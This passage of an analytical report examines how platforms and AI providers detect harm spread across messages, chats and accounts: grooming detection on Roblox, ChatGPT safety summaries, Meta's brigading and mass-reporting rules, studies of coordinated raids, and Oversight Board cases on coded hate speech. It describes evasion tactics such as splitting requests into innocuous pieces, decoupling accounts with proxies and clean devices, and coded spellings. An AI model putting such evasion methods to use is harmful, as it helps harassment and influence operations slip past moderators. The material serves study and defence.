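The roughly 1,200 reports went to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States. Roblox also says Sentinel's proactive approach accounted for 35% of the cases detected in the first half of 2025, often before anyone could have reported the user. Groomed children may not realise what is happening or may be afraid to tell anyone, so a system that doesn't wait for their reports is valuable.

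Neither number gives Sentinel's precision. Analysts could have looked into about 12,000 people in six months, if they reviewed ten flagged users for every report, or 1.2 million, if they reviewed 1,000. Precision is probably low by design because, according to InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids*, Sentinel prioritizes recall and relies on experts to screen out the mistakes. That may be sensible for such a serious harm, but one drawback is that analysts read the private chats of people who did nothing wrong.

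The 35% is a share of the cases that Roblox found, so it isn't recall either. Sentinel accounted for 17.5% of all the grooming on the platform if Roblox found half of it, and 3.5% if Roblox found a tenth. The reports also concern potential attempts at exploitation, and Roblox doesn't say how many the police confirmed.

Roblox gave the same figure of about 35% in a May 2026 letter, excerpted in Beyond the Vote (2026), to a British parliamentary committee. Roblox may have been repeating the 2025 number. By then the company had also begun to require facial age estimation before anyone could chat, which should prevent some grooming before there are any messages to score.

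Preventing contact has not worked perfectly. In tests earlier in 2026, the Australian regulator eSafety found that adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Roblox believes it was meeting its legal obligations, but it agreed to close this gap and hire an independent auditor. *Survivors of sexual abuse told lawmakers about their experiences on Roblox* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that in November, survivors and experts told a US Senate subcommittee how predators groom children on the platform. Testimony can't show how often Sentinel misses a case, but the audit might if it covers Sentinel as well as the limits on contact.

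### How researchers score an early warning

Researchers have worked with much less data than Roblox has. For years their standard test came from PAN-2012, a competition to identify sexual predators in chat logs. The organisers used grooming chats from the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose adult volunteers posed as children to help catch offenders. They mixed these with logs from public chat services, including sexual conversations between consenting adults. They split each chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes, which produced about 222,000 segments, of which only 2.58% came from grooming chats.

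*Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) reports that, because the data were so unbalanced, most competitors worked in two stages, combining information about conversations and users. The winning team first picked out suspicious segments and then identified the predator among the participants. One system from this line of work reached an F-score of 87.3%. Its designers assumed that predators usually approach children in the same way, but other research has identified three types of predator with different approaches.

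PAN-2012 tested whether software could recognise grooming, but not whether it could do so in time to help. Its chat segments were short and in no particular order, so nobody could tell how far a chat had gone before a system detected the grooming. Vogt and colleagues therefore combined full-length grooming chats with harmless segments from PAN-2012 and had their software check after each new message whether to raise a warning. It never classifies an unfinished chat as safe, because a groomer could then get past it with a long, harmless opening.

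The system uses BERT to read a moving window of 50 messages. A second step raises a warning only when enough of the last ten windows look suspicious, so that one odd exchange doesn't set it off. Requiring more suspicious windows makes the warnings more precise, but they come later and miss more cases.

To judge accuracy and speed together, they used a measure called latency-weighted F1. Latency, written l, is the number of messages exchanged before the warning:

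penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1)))

speed = 1 − median penalty

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

The penalty for a warning is 0 after the first message and approaches 1 as the warning comes later, at a rate set by p. Earlier researchers had usually chosen p so that the penalty reached 0.5 at the median chat length, which is 1,055 messages for these grooming chats. Vogt and colleagues considered that far too late and chose 90 messages instead, which makes p about 0.0123. The median chat had about 20 grooming messages by that point.

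The best version of their system gave its median warning after 18 messages. The penalty is then −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0123 × 17)), or about 0.10, so the speed is about 0.90. Multiplying that by the F1 of 0.89 gives roughly 0.80. The published score, averaged over three training runs, is 0.81. A version with a larger model had almost the same F1, 0.88, but its median warning came after 54 messages and it scored only 0.67, partly because one of its training runs went badly.

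The measure has two weaknesses. Because speed depends on the median, a system that warns promptly in just over half the chats it catches gets the same speed score whether its other warnings are slightly late or come after the abuse. A system can also get full credit for warning after "hello", before anything in the chat justifies it. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) addresses the second problem by labelling individual turns and counting a warning in a grooming chat as correct only if it comes at a turn labelled as grooming.

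False alarms would also be a problem where grooming is rare. The best version had a precision of 0.82, but about 11% of the test segments came from grooming chats. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the harmless segments. If one segment in 10,000 came from a grooming chat, the same error rates would produce roughly 270 false alarms for every correct one. The software might wrongly flag a complete harmless chat more often than a short segment, since a full chat gives it many more chances to raise an alarm.

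The chats also differ from real ones in that they contain no emojis and, because the victims are adult decoys, lack the extortion and forceful persuasion that occur with children. Vogt and colleagues say their models are not ready for real use, where a false alarm could bring the police to an innocent person and a missed case could lead to an assault. Roblox has far more realistic data, but it hasn't published Sentinel's F1 score or how many messages usually pass before a flag.

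### Safety summaries in ChatGPT

Users of an assistant can also spread warning signs over several chats, often without meaning to, because they start a new chat for each subject. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that a former colleague ruined his life and deserves to suffer. On Thursday, in a new chat, he asks what time people usually leave a particular office building. Couriers and job applicants might ask the same question, so Thursday's chat alone would give no reason for caution.

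OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries for such cases. These are short, factual notes about things in earlier chats that could matter for safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in a later chat to calm the user, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative. In the invented case, a note about Monday's threat could lead ChatGPT to ask why the man wants to know.

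OpenAI's notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, although the company may try similar methods for biological and cyber risks. ChatGPT uses the notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time. The company says they are not a general memory of the user. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long the model should consider it.

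OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations and reported the improvement in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. The last column of the table is calculated from those figures, using the fact that a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

| Test | Type of harm | Reported gain | Highest possible rate before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chat | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
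| One long chat | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several chats | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several chats | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

These are relative gains, and OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after. A gain of 50% could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% of cases, or from 60% to 90%. The figures do show that the old model had serious trouble with these cases, since it must have failed at least a third of the time when signs of harm to others were spread over several chats.

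OpenAI also wrote the test cases and decided what counted as a safe response. It deliberately made the cases hard, so the results don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use. Only the gains across several chats involved safety summaries, and they also reflect training in how to use them. The gains within a single long chat came from new policies and training. OpenAI ran the multi-chat tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time.

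In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying. If ChatGPT misunderstands a remark in an ordinary chat, the user can usually see the mistake in the reply and correct it. But a mistake in a safety summary could make the model respond more cautiously in a later chat without the user knowing why, and OpenAI mentions no way for users to read or correct the notes.

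OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without safety summaries. This is reassuring about most users, but an average over everyday chats could easily hide the effect on the people most likely to get a summary by mistake, such as a crime novelist or someone who was furious on Monday and had calmed down by Thursday. We don't know how often the model writes summaries about people who pose no danger to themselves or others.

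In October 2026 OpenAI announced further measures that depend on a user's recent history. If recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A user whose history is misjudged could then lose access to ChatGPT as well as get less complete answers. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026), which would be a natural place to give the missing error rates.

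### What each system remembers and who acts on it

Sentinel adds up signals that are too weak to mean much alone, while a safety summary carries forward something a model has already flagged as important. If a user dropped a faint hint in each of five chats, and none was clear enough for a note, ChatGPT would have nothing to add up, whereas Sentinel was built to catch such a pattern. But a skewness of 3.7 doesn't show what the user wanted or whom they were talking about. A one-sentence note can record that the user threatened a former colleague, and the model needs that information in a later chat.

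A provider could combine the two, keeping scores for weak signals and writing a note only when together they suggest harm. Finding examples to compare conversations with would be the hard part. Groomers tend to ask similar questions about age, location and parents, and Roblox has thousands of confirmed snippets to compare them with. Providers probably have far fewer confirmed cases of people who planned violence while talking to an assistant, and those conversations may have less in common.

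Both systems could also miss a pattern that develops slowly enough, because Sentinel uses a rolling window of recent messages and OpenAI keeps its notes for a limited time. Keeping the data longer would let them detect more of these cases but would also mean storing more private information.

These methods affect users' privacy differently. Roblox does not encrypt private chats, so it can score every message, and after a flag its analysts may also read what the user's friends wrote. Vogt and colleagues point out that scanning on a company's servers can't work with end-to-end encryption, where only the people in a chat can read it. They tested a model small enough to run on a phone, but its precision was 0.69, compared with 0.82 for their best version. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) proposes using federated learning to train such a detector without collecting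 everyone's messages. Each device trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes.

An assistant's model already processes every message, so scoring the messages adds fairly little intrusion. A safety summary adds more because it creates a new record about the user. A leaked note that someone has considered suicide would do much more damage than a leaked list of similarity scores. The time limit therefore protects the user, even though it also reduces what the system can catch.

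With Sentinel, a person decides what to do about a flag and can report the user to outside authorities. With a safety summary, the model talking to the user acts on the note by changing its reply. This is faster, and a mistake usually does less harm, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence than Roblox would need for a report. But a more careful reply doesn't warn the former colleague, and the man can look up the office's hours somewhere else.

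Both systems follow one account at a time. If a groomer opens a second account, or the man on Thursday uses a different login, the new account starts with no history.

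## Harm spread over many accounts

Systems that follow one account at a time also struggle with attacks in which each account does very little. Suppose a nurse posts a photo from a vaccination clinic, and 100 strangers reply within an hour. One asks how she sleeps at night, another writes "We see you", and a third wonders whether her employer reads her page. Many platforms would allow each of these comments, so a reviewer who judged them separately might correctly leave them all up.

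The nurse receives all 100 comments. She could ignore or block one rude stranger, but blocking 100 accounts takes an evening, and more may arrive the next day. If she deletes the photo to make the comments stop, the commenters have silenced her without breaking a rule.

Meta uses the term "brigading" for coordinated efforts to intimidate and silence people, often through repetitive direct messages or mass comments. Mass reporting usually has the same aim but works through false complaints to the platform.

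### Meta's 2021 rules

In June 2021, Facebook (now Meta) discussed mass harassment at an internal policy forum. The slides, *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), acknowledge that a large group writing to one person may be harassing them or taking part in ordinary activism. The proposed policy was based on four elements of each case, with each element rated by how much it was likely to add to the impact on the target.

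| Element | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Private individuals, a politician's constituents | Public figures, accounts with a wide reach | State-linked actors, adversarial networks |
| Coordination | No evidence of any | Calls to action, encouragement | Extensive, covert or adversarial networks |
| Behaviour | Permitted posts in public | Objectionable content in private spaces, such as an inbox | Rule-breaking content, or targeting based on a protected characteristic |
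| Target | Companies, brands, governments | Anyone targeted as an individual | People vulnerable to brigading, such as minors and human rights defenders |

If an activist had urged followers to comment on the nurse's photo, the case would rate low for actor and behaviour and medium for coordination and target. If a government agency had covertly run the 100 accounts, the ratings for actor and coordination would be high, even though the comments were identical.

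Facebook named combinations of ratings that would justify one of two responses, rather than turning the ratings into a single score. The first response was to disable a whole network of accounts, which required evidence of mobilised coordination (the high rating in the table) and approval from a special internal review. For state-linked networks, any behaviour towards an individual could count, while other adversarial networks had to have used at least objectionable content.

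The second response was to penalise individual accounts, and a call to action was enough evidence of coordination to do so. When the target was especially vulnerable, Facebook would remove the content regardless of what it said and record a strike against the account. When people sent objectionable messages to anyone's inbox, Facebook would block them from some Messenger features.

Removing a whole network makes it harder for the group to re-form, but it could also remove members who never harassed anybody. Penalising accounts individually avoids some of that risk, though the organisers can recruit replacements.

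Later in 2021, Meta announced the resulting rules in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment*, by Davis, its head of safety. The company would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as victims of violent tragedies and government dissidents, "even if the content on its own wouldn't violate our policies". For everyone else, the rule covered objectionable content in personal spaces, such as direct messages and comments on a personal profile.

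Reviewers can't apply the rule for people at risk by reading a post alone, as they do in post-by-post moderation. Davis said enforcement would require additional information or context. The rule might still not help the nurse, because "We see you" may not count as objectionable and she would have to show that she was at heightened risk.

### The networks Meta removed

Facebook had already begun to act against groups of real people. Its earlier removals had focused on influence operations that used fake identities, but in 2021 it removed accounts, Pages and Groups run by people associated with Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. These people mostly used their own accounts, sometimes with duplicates. Facebook did not ban all Querdenken content. In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher argued that when a tightly organised group repeatedly breaks the rules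 together, the potential harm far exceeds that of each post.

In December 2021 Meta reported its first removals under its new brigading and mass reporting policies (Gleicher, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*). The brigading network began in Italy and France and had links to V_V, an anti-vaccination conspiracy movement. Its members used real, duplicate and fake accounts to flood the posts of doctors, journalists and elected officials with comments. Graphika's *Viral Vendetta* (2021) describes V_V as what appeared to be a sprawling populist movement, so Meta had to separate the people organising harassment from a much larger group who shared their opinions. Meta again left the movement's other content up. The announcement doesn't give an error rate, so it is hard to judge how well Meta separated the two groups.

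The mass reporting network was in Vietnam. Its members filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. They too relied mainly on real and duplicate accounts.

Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of about 300 accounts in India that harassed activists, comedians and actors over posts the group considered offensive to Hindus. When some targets hid or deleted their posts, the attackers celebrated a "successful raid". Meta's automated systems had already disabled many of the accounts for hate speech and harassment, but the group carried on with others, which is the main argument for removing a network all at once.

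In Indonesia, Meta removed about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages that falsely reported people, mostly within the Wahhabi Muslim community, for offences such as terrorism and hate speech. When members discussed their targets, they replaced letters with numbers to avoid detection, much like users of algospeak. They also created fake accounts in the names of real people and used them to report those people for impersonation.

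Meta's investigators first studied such networks by hand, to avoid silencing innocent users, and planned to automate detection as they learned what the networks had in common. The company's current reporting doesn't show how far it has automated the detection of brigading. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) has sections on fraud, covert influence operations, AI security, terrorist organisations and surveillance companies, but none on brigading or mass reporting. Meta's security pages still list both as threats, so their absence from the report is not evidence that either has become rare.

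The 2026 report shows how coordinated networks have changed. Every covert influence network in it used generative AI. One commercial operation based in Israel connected its fake accounts to an AI company's model, which wrote comments to fit each post. The operation used the comments to make its own accounts look popular, but someone could use the same method to harass a person without repeating a message. Meta says it still found these networks through their behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. That is encouraging, although the report covers only networks that Meta caught.

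### How researchers studied raids

Outside researchers can't see the technical traces, so they have studied public comments. On Reddit, users of one community often link to a discussion in another, and some of their fellow members follow it and comment. Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, examined 137,113 such links between 36,000 communities over 40 months.

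Some members would have commented even without the links, so the researchers compared each linked discussion with an unlinked one posted in the same community at about the same time. In the 12 hours after a link, comments by members of the linking community rose to 8.8 times their earlier number in the linked discussions, and to 1.6 times in the comparison discussions. The researchers counted any rise to more than 1.6 times as a "mobilisation" and found 22,075. This threshold is low, because a discussion that went from one such comment to two would pass it.

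A classifier with about 80% accuracy then judged whether the post containing the link was hostile. It labelled 1,809 of the mobilisations negative, so that number is approximate. Moderators deleted 20.5% of comments in the affected discussions, compared with 0.8% in similar ones. Afterwards the attackers tended to become more active in the community they had attacked, and its own members less active.

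Kumar and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of the negative mobilisations. Highly active members posted the links, while the members who followed those links to attack were less active than average. A platform that punished only the abusive commenters would therefore tend to miss the people who posted the links. Members who argued back, often angrily, were more likely to stay active. People who were already committed to a community may be more willing to defend it, so this doesn't prove that arguing back helps.

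Raids on YouTube often start on another site. Someone posts a link to a video on 4chan, perhaps adding "you know what to do", and hateful comments soon appear under the video. In *You Know What to Do*, Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018) tried to predict at upload which videos would be raided. They used 428 raided videos from 2016, which earlier researchers had identified by the rate of hateful comments and by how closely the comments' timing matched activity in the 4chan discussion. They compared these with 789 videos that 4chan users had linked to but not raided, and 14,444 ordinary ones.

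The system used each video's title, tags and other details, its thumbnail and a transcript of the speech. It reached an AUC of 0.94, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen raided video a higher score than a randomly chosen other video 94% of the time. But the test set contained only 85 raided videos among almost 15,000, and one version flagged roughly 1,700 videos to find about 70 of them, a precision of 0.04. The proportion of raided videos on YouTube as a whole would be much lower.

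The researchers also tested the system only on videos that someone had already posted on 4chan. The AUC fell to 0.80, because the raided and unraided videos were now more alike, but precision rose to 0.35. Knowing that a video had appeared on 4chan was worth more to a moderator than the better AUC. (A later project, *TUBERAIDER* (2023), works in the other direction and tries to trace raids to the communities they came from.)

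Such predictions could also burden the people they are meant to protect. Words such as "black" and "police" were common in the raided videos. If YouTube had closed the comments on every flagged video, it would have restricted many people for discussing race or policing.

The 2021 raids on Twitch relied much more on automation. Twitch hosts live video with a public chat beside it, and that summer bots began to flood streamers' chats with racist, antisemitic and anti-LGBTQ messages. Han, Seering and colleagues (2023) collected 244.7 million messages from 9,664 popular channels over two weeks that September for *Hate Raids on Twitch*.

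The researchers started with a list of 1.3 million suspected bots that Twitch users had compiled to protect one another. Of these, 516 had posted relevant messages in the sample. They then searched for nearly identical messages from other accounts, requiring 95% similarity so that a few random characters wouldn't hide a copy. This added 1,067 bots. They treated bot messages that arrived within two minutes of each other as part of the same raid.

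About 98% of the raid messages attacked people's identity. Overall, the attackers seemed to choose channels without much regard to who the streamer was. But Twitch's tags, which were meant to help people find a community, also helped attackers find targets. Among streamers who used tags to describe themselves, attackers disproportionately hit those with tags such as "Black" or "LGBTQ+". The method couldn't detect raids by people who wrote their own messages, and it left out small channels.

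Twitch's users responded faster than the company did. Volunteers built blocking tools that tens of thousands of streamers adopted, and kept updating them as the attackers adapted. The volunteers could do this because they could all see the attacks.

### Telling an attack from a crowd

A sudden crowd is weak evidence of an attack. About 92% of the mobilisations that Kumar and colleagues found began with a neutral or friendly link, and the deletion rate in those discussions didn't rise significantly. Evidence of planning helps identify an attack, but people also plan petitions and protests.

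Suppose an airline strands its passengers, and someone posts, "Tell them what you think." That evening, five thousand angry comments appear on the company's page, many with the same wording. This would rate fairly low in Facebook's grid, since customers are writing to a company. If the same angry crowd wrote instead to a check-in clerk whose name appeared in a video, the rating for the target would rise. This seems right, because an airline can employ people to read complaints and a clerk can't. So moderators using the grid can consider whom a crowd is writing to, and don't always need to settle whether it is coordinated.

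Most of Meta's rules on this kind of harm still depend on whether the accounts coordinated. The outside experts whom Facebook consulted agreed that a coordinated attack could do more damage than an organic one, but some warned that the company would have trouble telling the two apart. After one person's angry post, some followers may act because they were asked to and others because they are angry too. According to the slides, there was also no broadly accepted way to detect or measure brigading.

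Two kinds of evidence don't depend on the comments themselves. People may choose a target and boast about the results in a discussion elsewhere, and the same accounts may repeatedly attack unrelated people. Mariconti and colleagues cite both as signs that the YouTube raids were carried out by "serial" raiders rather than viewers who happened to dislike a video.

A spontaneous crowd can frighten someone as much as a coordinated one, but Meta's rule against mass harassment doesn't apply to it if each comment is permitted on its own. The target may have to rely on tools that don't require proof of coordination. Davis mentions several, including blocking and Instagram's Restrict and Limits features.

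### Complaints as weapons

The Vietnamese and Indonesian networks show how people can abuse a platform's trust in user reports. A thousand reports might come from a thousand upset users or from one group with a list of targets. If software removes a post after enough reports, the group can get the posts it targets taken down.

Some attackers also provoke the posts they report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes notes from a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement about a campaign against Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government. According to the notes, operators posted abuse under Hui's posts on X, got him to argue back and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account but did not confirm the reason. A reviewer who saw only Hui's side of the argument could easily have upheld the complaints.

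The same user mentioned AI-generated screenshots being used as evidence for false reports. Complaints are therefore useful for deciding what to review, but their number shouldn't decide the outcome. A platform can check whether the complainants are connected, and it needs to check the thread and its own records instead of trusting a screenshot.

Nobody else can see a user's chat with an assistant and report it, but a provider that accepts tips from the public could still receive a fabricated screenshot of one. The provider can at least compare the screenshot with its own logs if it still has them.

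### One operation behind several assistant accounts

Many people have two accounts with an assistant for innocent reasons, such as keeping work separate from private life. Others open a second account to get round a ban, as the user behind the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, did with ChatGPT. Organised groups may use several accounts because several people share the work.

In one case in the February 2026 report, ChatGPT users apparently in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere wrote comments about the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader. When the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* criticised him, the group posted complaints under the magazine's unrelated posts about music. One user asked for help following instructions for each fake social media account to post 20 times a day.

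One assistant account can also supply posts to many social media accounts. A user connected with Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. Six different X accounts then published six of them. People on X would have seen what looked like six separate opinions, but OpenAI had a record of the single request behind them. One post got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, a difference OpenAI attributes mainly to how many followers each account had.

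An operation can also divide its work into requests that look harmless individually. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts, probably in China, whose users asked for polite emails inviting American officials to paid consultations, the locations of federal offices, and help installing face-swapping software. A recruiter or a hobbyist might make any of these requests. Together, they resembled an intelligence service's attempt to recruit sources, especially since the operation involved a consulting firm that seemed to be a front. OpenAI describes this motive only as a possibility, and it found no evidence that anyone had replied to the emails.

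The user who wrote about Hui Bo provided the clearest view of organised harassment. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found small numbers of social media posts with a hashtag from the progress report.

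The user's other reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government, with 300 operators in one province and thousands of accounts, many of them fake. In one campaign, operators said they had used more than 50 fake accounts against a single pro-Taiwan account on X. They posted hostile comments, sent terrorist images in private messages and filed false reports. Other operators spread a fake obituary for a living dissident and falsely tied three others to a sex scandal.

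Much of this comes from an official describing the unit's own achievements, so it may be exaggerated. OpenAI matched some of the claims to public posts but couldn't check others. Most of the unit's posts seem to have drawn little attention. By its own figures, fewer than 150 of its more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms got over 300 shares or comments. These figures are a poor measure of the harm to the targets, because 50 hostile accounts can frighten someone even if nobody else reads their posts.

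The refusal did not prevent the campaign against Takaichi. OpenAI learned about the wider operation because an official asked for help editing reports. A classifier that checked only for abusive text might have missed those requests, since editing a report is a common use of an assistant.

### Which signals carry over

Providers can connect accounts using many of the same signals that platforms use. Accounts may share a payment method, device or network address, be active at the same hours, or send nearly identical prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company focuses on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". In the consulting case, the firm claimed to be in Hong Kong, but investigators noted that the users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China. The users were mostly active during mainland office hours and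 connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

None of these signals is strong alone. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and an operation controls 20 of them. If one innocent account in 10,000 matches the operation's hours, language and use of a VPN, investigators will find about 10,000 innocent accounts along with the 20. If they add a second, unrelated signal that only one innocent account in 1,000 matches, about ten innocent accounts will remain. But signals are often related. Colleagues in an honest company share an office network, a language and working hours, so they could match both signals.

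Organised groups also try to remove the links between their accounts. One Iranian network in Meta's 2026 report used proxies and clean devices so that its accounts would have little in common. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be sold once they were older and looked more trustworthy. An AI assistant provider could be misled in the same way if it trusted older accounts more.

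An AI provider lacks most of the public signals available on social media. Kumar and colleagues could see who replied to whom, Mariconti and colleagues could measure how fast hateful comments arrived, and Twitch users could warn one another about bots. A provider can't see comments accumulating on a target's page unless it looks for them, and the target doesn't know that an assistant wrote some of them.

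But the provider may see the planning. Users paste in their managers' instructions, explain whom they want to discredit and ask for help with the tools. In one case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the accounts' users asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. A marketing agency might ask for the same code, but these users had also asked for social media posts and for edits to internal work reports.

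### Sharing signals between companies

The platform sees the attack and the provider may see the preparation, so each has evidence that the other lacks. OpenAI began investigating one Russian operation after a lead from Meta. A ChatGPT user was writing articles and posts about African politics, and some of them appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as local news outlets. Meta removed the Pages and OpenAI banned the account. The user had also asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, so Google may have held some of the evidence too.

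A lead of this kind can help a provider as 4chan links helped the YouTube classifier. The provider can start with a few web addresses or phrases instead of searching all its users for a rare kind of misuse. Meta publishes such indicators for other investigators. They can often be useful without revealing a private conversation, as with the hashtag that led OpenAI to the posts about Takaichi.

Child protection has a more formal arrangement called Lantern, run by the Tech Coalition. Member companies use it to share signals, such as usernames and email addresses, about accounts that may be involved in the sexual exploitation of children. An adult who meets a child in a game and then moves the conversation to a messaging app may look harmless to either company alone. The company that receives a signal is meant to treat it as a reason to investigate under its own rules, not as proof.

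That condition matters because sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly labels someone a groomer and five others ban the account without checking, the person loses access to six services and may not know where the error began. A mass reporting network that deceived one platform could also cause bans on others. Companies could reduce the risk by giving each signal a reason and an expiry date, and by telling one another when an appeal succeeds.

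Sharing also can't cover models that run on an operation's own computers. According to the Chinese user's reports, the teams had tried local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. No provider sees what people ask those copies to do, so the platform where the comments appear may be the first company able to notice the operation.

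## What reviewers see, and why they miss coded harm

After software or a user flags a coded post, someone still has to work out what it means. The Oversight Board, which rules on some of Meta's disputed decisions, has published several cases in which users reported a coded post and Meta left it up. The Board describes what the software did with the reports, what the reviewers decided and how Meta later explained the mistake. These cases can't show how often reviewers miss coded posts, because the Board often picks cases for the problems they expose, but they show in unusual detail how it happens.

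### Forty decisions on one cartoon

In December 2021, a Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" with a Croatian voiceover. Rats take over the city of Knin, a piper from the village of Čavoglave leads them into a tractor, and they disappear forever. The narrator never mentions Serbs, but Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the 1990s. When Croatian forces retook it in 1995, some Serbs fled on tractors. Čavoglave is the birthplace of a singer whose band recorded an anti-Serb war song.

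The video drew more than 380,000 views and 397 reports, according to the Oversight Board's 2022 decision *Knin cartoon*. Croatian-speaking reviewers judged it about 40 times, mostly on appeal. They all found that it broke no rule, and none escalated it to Meta's specialists.

If each review had independently had even a 10% chance of catching the violation, the chance that all 40 would miss it was about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). So something the reviewers had in common probably led them to the same answer. They probably understood the references, since the comments show that ordinary viewers did. But Meta had told reviewers to apply the letter of its policy and not to evaluate intent. The policy banned comparisons between ethnic groups and certain animals, but didn't say whether the ban applied when a post never named the group. The Board concluded that reviewers were looking for an explicit comparison.

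Even Meta's policy team first decided that the cartoon broke only the spirit of the rule. Meta later told the Board that the cartoon also broke its letter and that every earlier review had been wrong. More reviews of the same kind would probably not have helped, because each reviewer would have answered the same narrow question.

After reviewers had cleared the post a certain number of times, Meta's software began to close new reports automatically. This is reasonable, because otherwise a group could keep complaining about a permitted post until some reviewer removed it. But Meta also encouraged reviewers to escalate "trending" content without giving them a clear threshold, and the Board thought the automatic closures might have kept reviewers from noticing how many people were complaining.

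The Board called the failure to escalate "a systemic breakdown" and asked Meta to state that the policy covers implicit references that people would reasonably understand. Meta agreed only in part, saying in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon* that it would remove implicit hate speech if someone escalated it and Meta could reasonably understand the user's intent. One of its examples is a picture of a neo-Nazi rally captioned "wow", which could express admiration or horror. That ambiguity is a fair reason for caution, but no reviewer had escalated the cartoon, so a rule that depends on escalation might not have changed the result.

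### Low scores and duplicate reports

In April 2023, a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with the words "Curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning" followed by a heart. The joke was that transgender people kill themselves and that this is welcome. The user had written "I am a transphobe" in their biography.

The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, from 2024, describes a post that 11 people reported a total of 12 times. Meta's software gave the first hate speech report low scores for severity and virality (how many views a post has accumulated) and closed it without sending it to a person. It then closed later hate speech reports as duplicates. Only two reports reached human reviewers, both under the policy on suicide and self-injury. Both reviewers left the post up, as did another who handled an appeal.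 Two appeals under the hate speech policy never reached a person.

In a progress report on the second half of 2025, Meta says it combines severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation into a ranking score. It doesn't give the formula, but suppose the software multiplied the three. A post with a severity of 8 out of 10, 500 views and an estimated 5% chance of breaking a rule would score 8 × 500 × 0.05 = 200. A mild insult with a severity of 2, 20,000 views and a 50% chance would score 20,000. If the software had recognized the pun in the first post and raised its estimate to 90%, that post would still have scored only 3,600. Better recognition of codes therefore wouldn't guarantee a review, because a cruel joke with a small audience could still rank below posts that were spreading more widely.

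The Board accepts that merging duplicate reports is reasonable at Meta's scale, but points out that it makes getting the first decision right more important. Here the first decision under the hate speech policy was a low score from software, and it determined the outcome of every later report under that policy. The false reporting campaigns in Vietnam and Indonesia give Meta good reason not to rely on the number of reports alone, but it could still let several complaints from unconnected people trigger one specialist review.

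When Meta reviews one report on behalf of several, its choice of report also matters. Meta acts on some kinds of bullying only if the target complains, so a stranger's report may fail where the target's would succeed. The Board has asked Meta to choose the report most likely to come from the target. Meta has agreed in part and is still working out how to do it.

Meta said the reviewers in the suicide queue also had the training and tools to act on hate speech. But someone who spends the day looking for encouragement of self-harm may be slower to notice an attack on a group. Meta also said that leaving the post up matched "a strict application of our internal guidelines". Those guidelines treat an attack on a flag alone as an attack on a concept, not on people. Meta later reasoned that the joke had to be about people, since a concept can't hang itself.

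The biography might have settled the question much sooner. Calling oneself a transphobe broke Meta's hate speech rules by itself. It also helped Meta understand the post, but only after the Board had taken up the case. The account also had enough earlier violations for Meta to disable it. The Board suggested that the software could consider a biography when it scores severity. This seems sensible if it only moves a post up the queue, because people also write biographies as jokes.

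The Board also suggested that Meta should always prioritise the most severe hate speech for review. This is harder to carry out, because the software would have to detect the hate speech before it could prioritise it, and in this case it didn't.

### Monkey emojis and missing language skills

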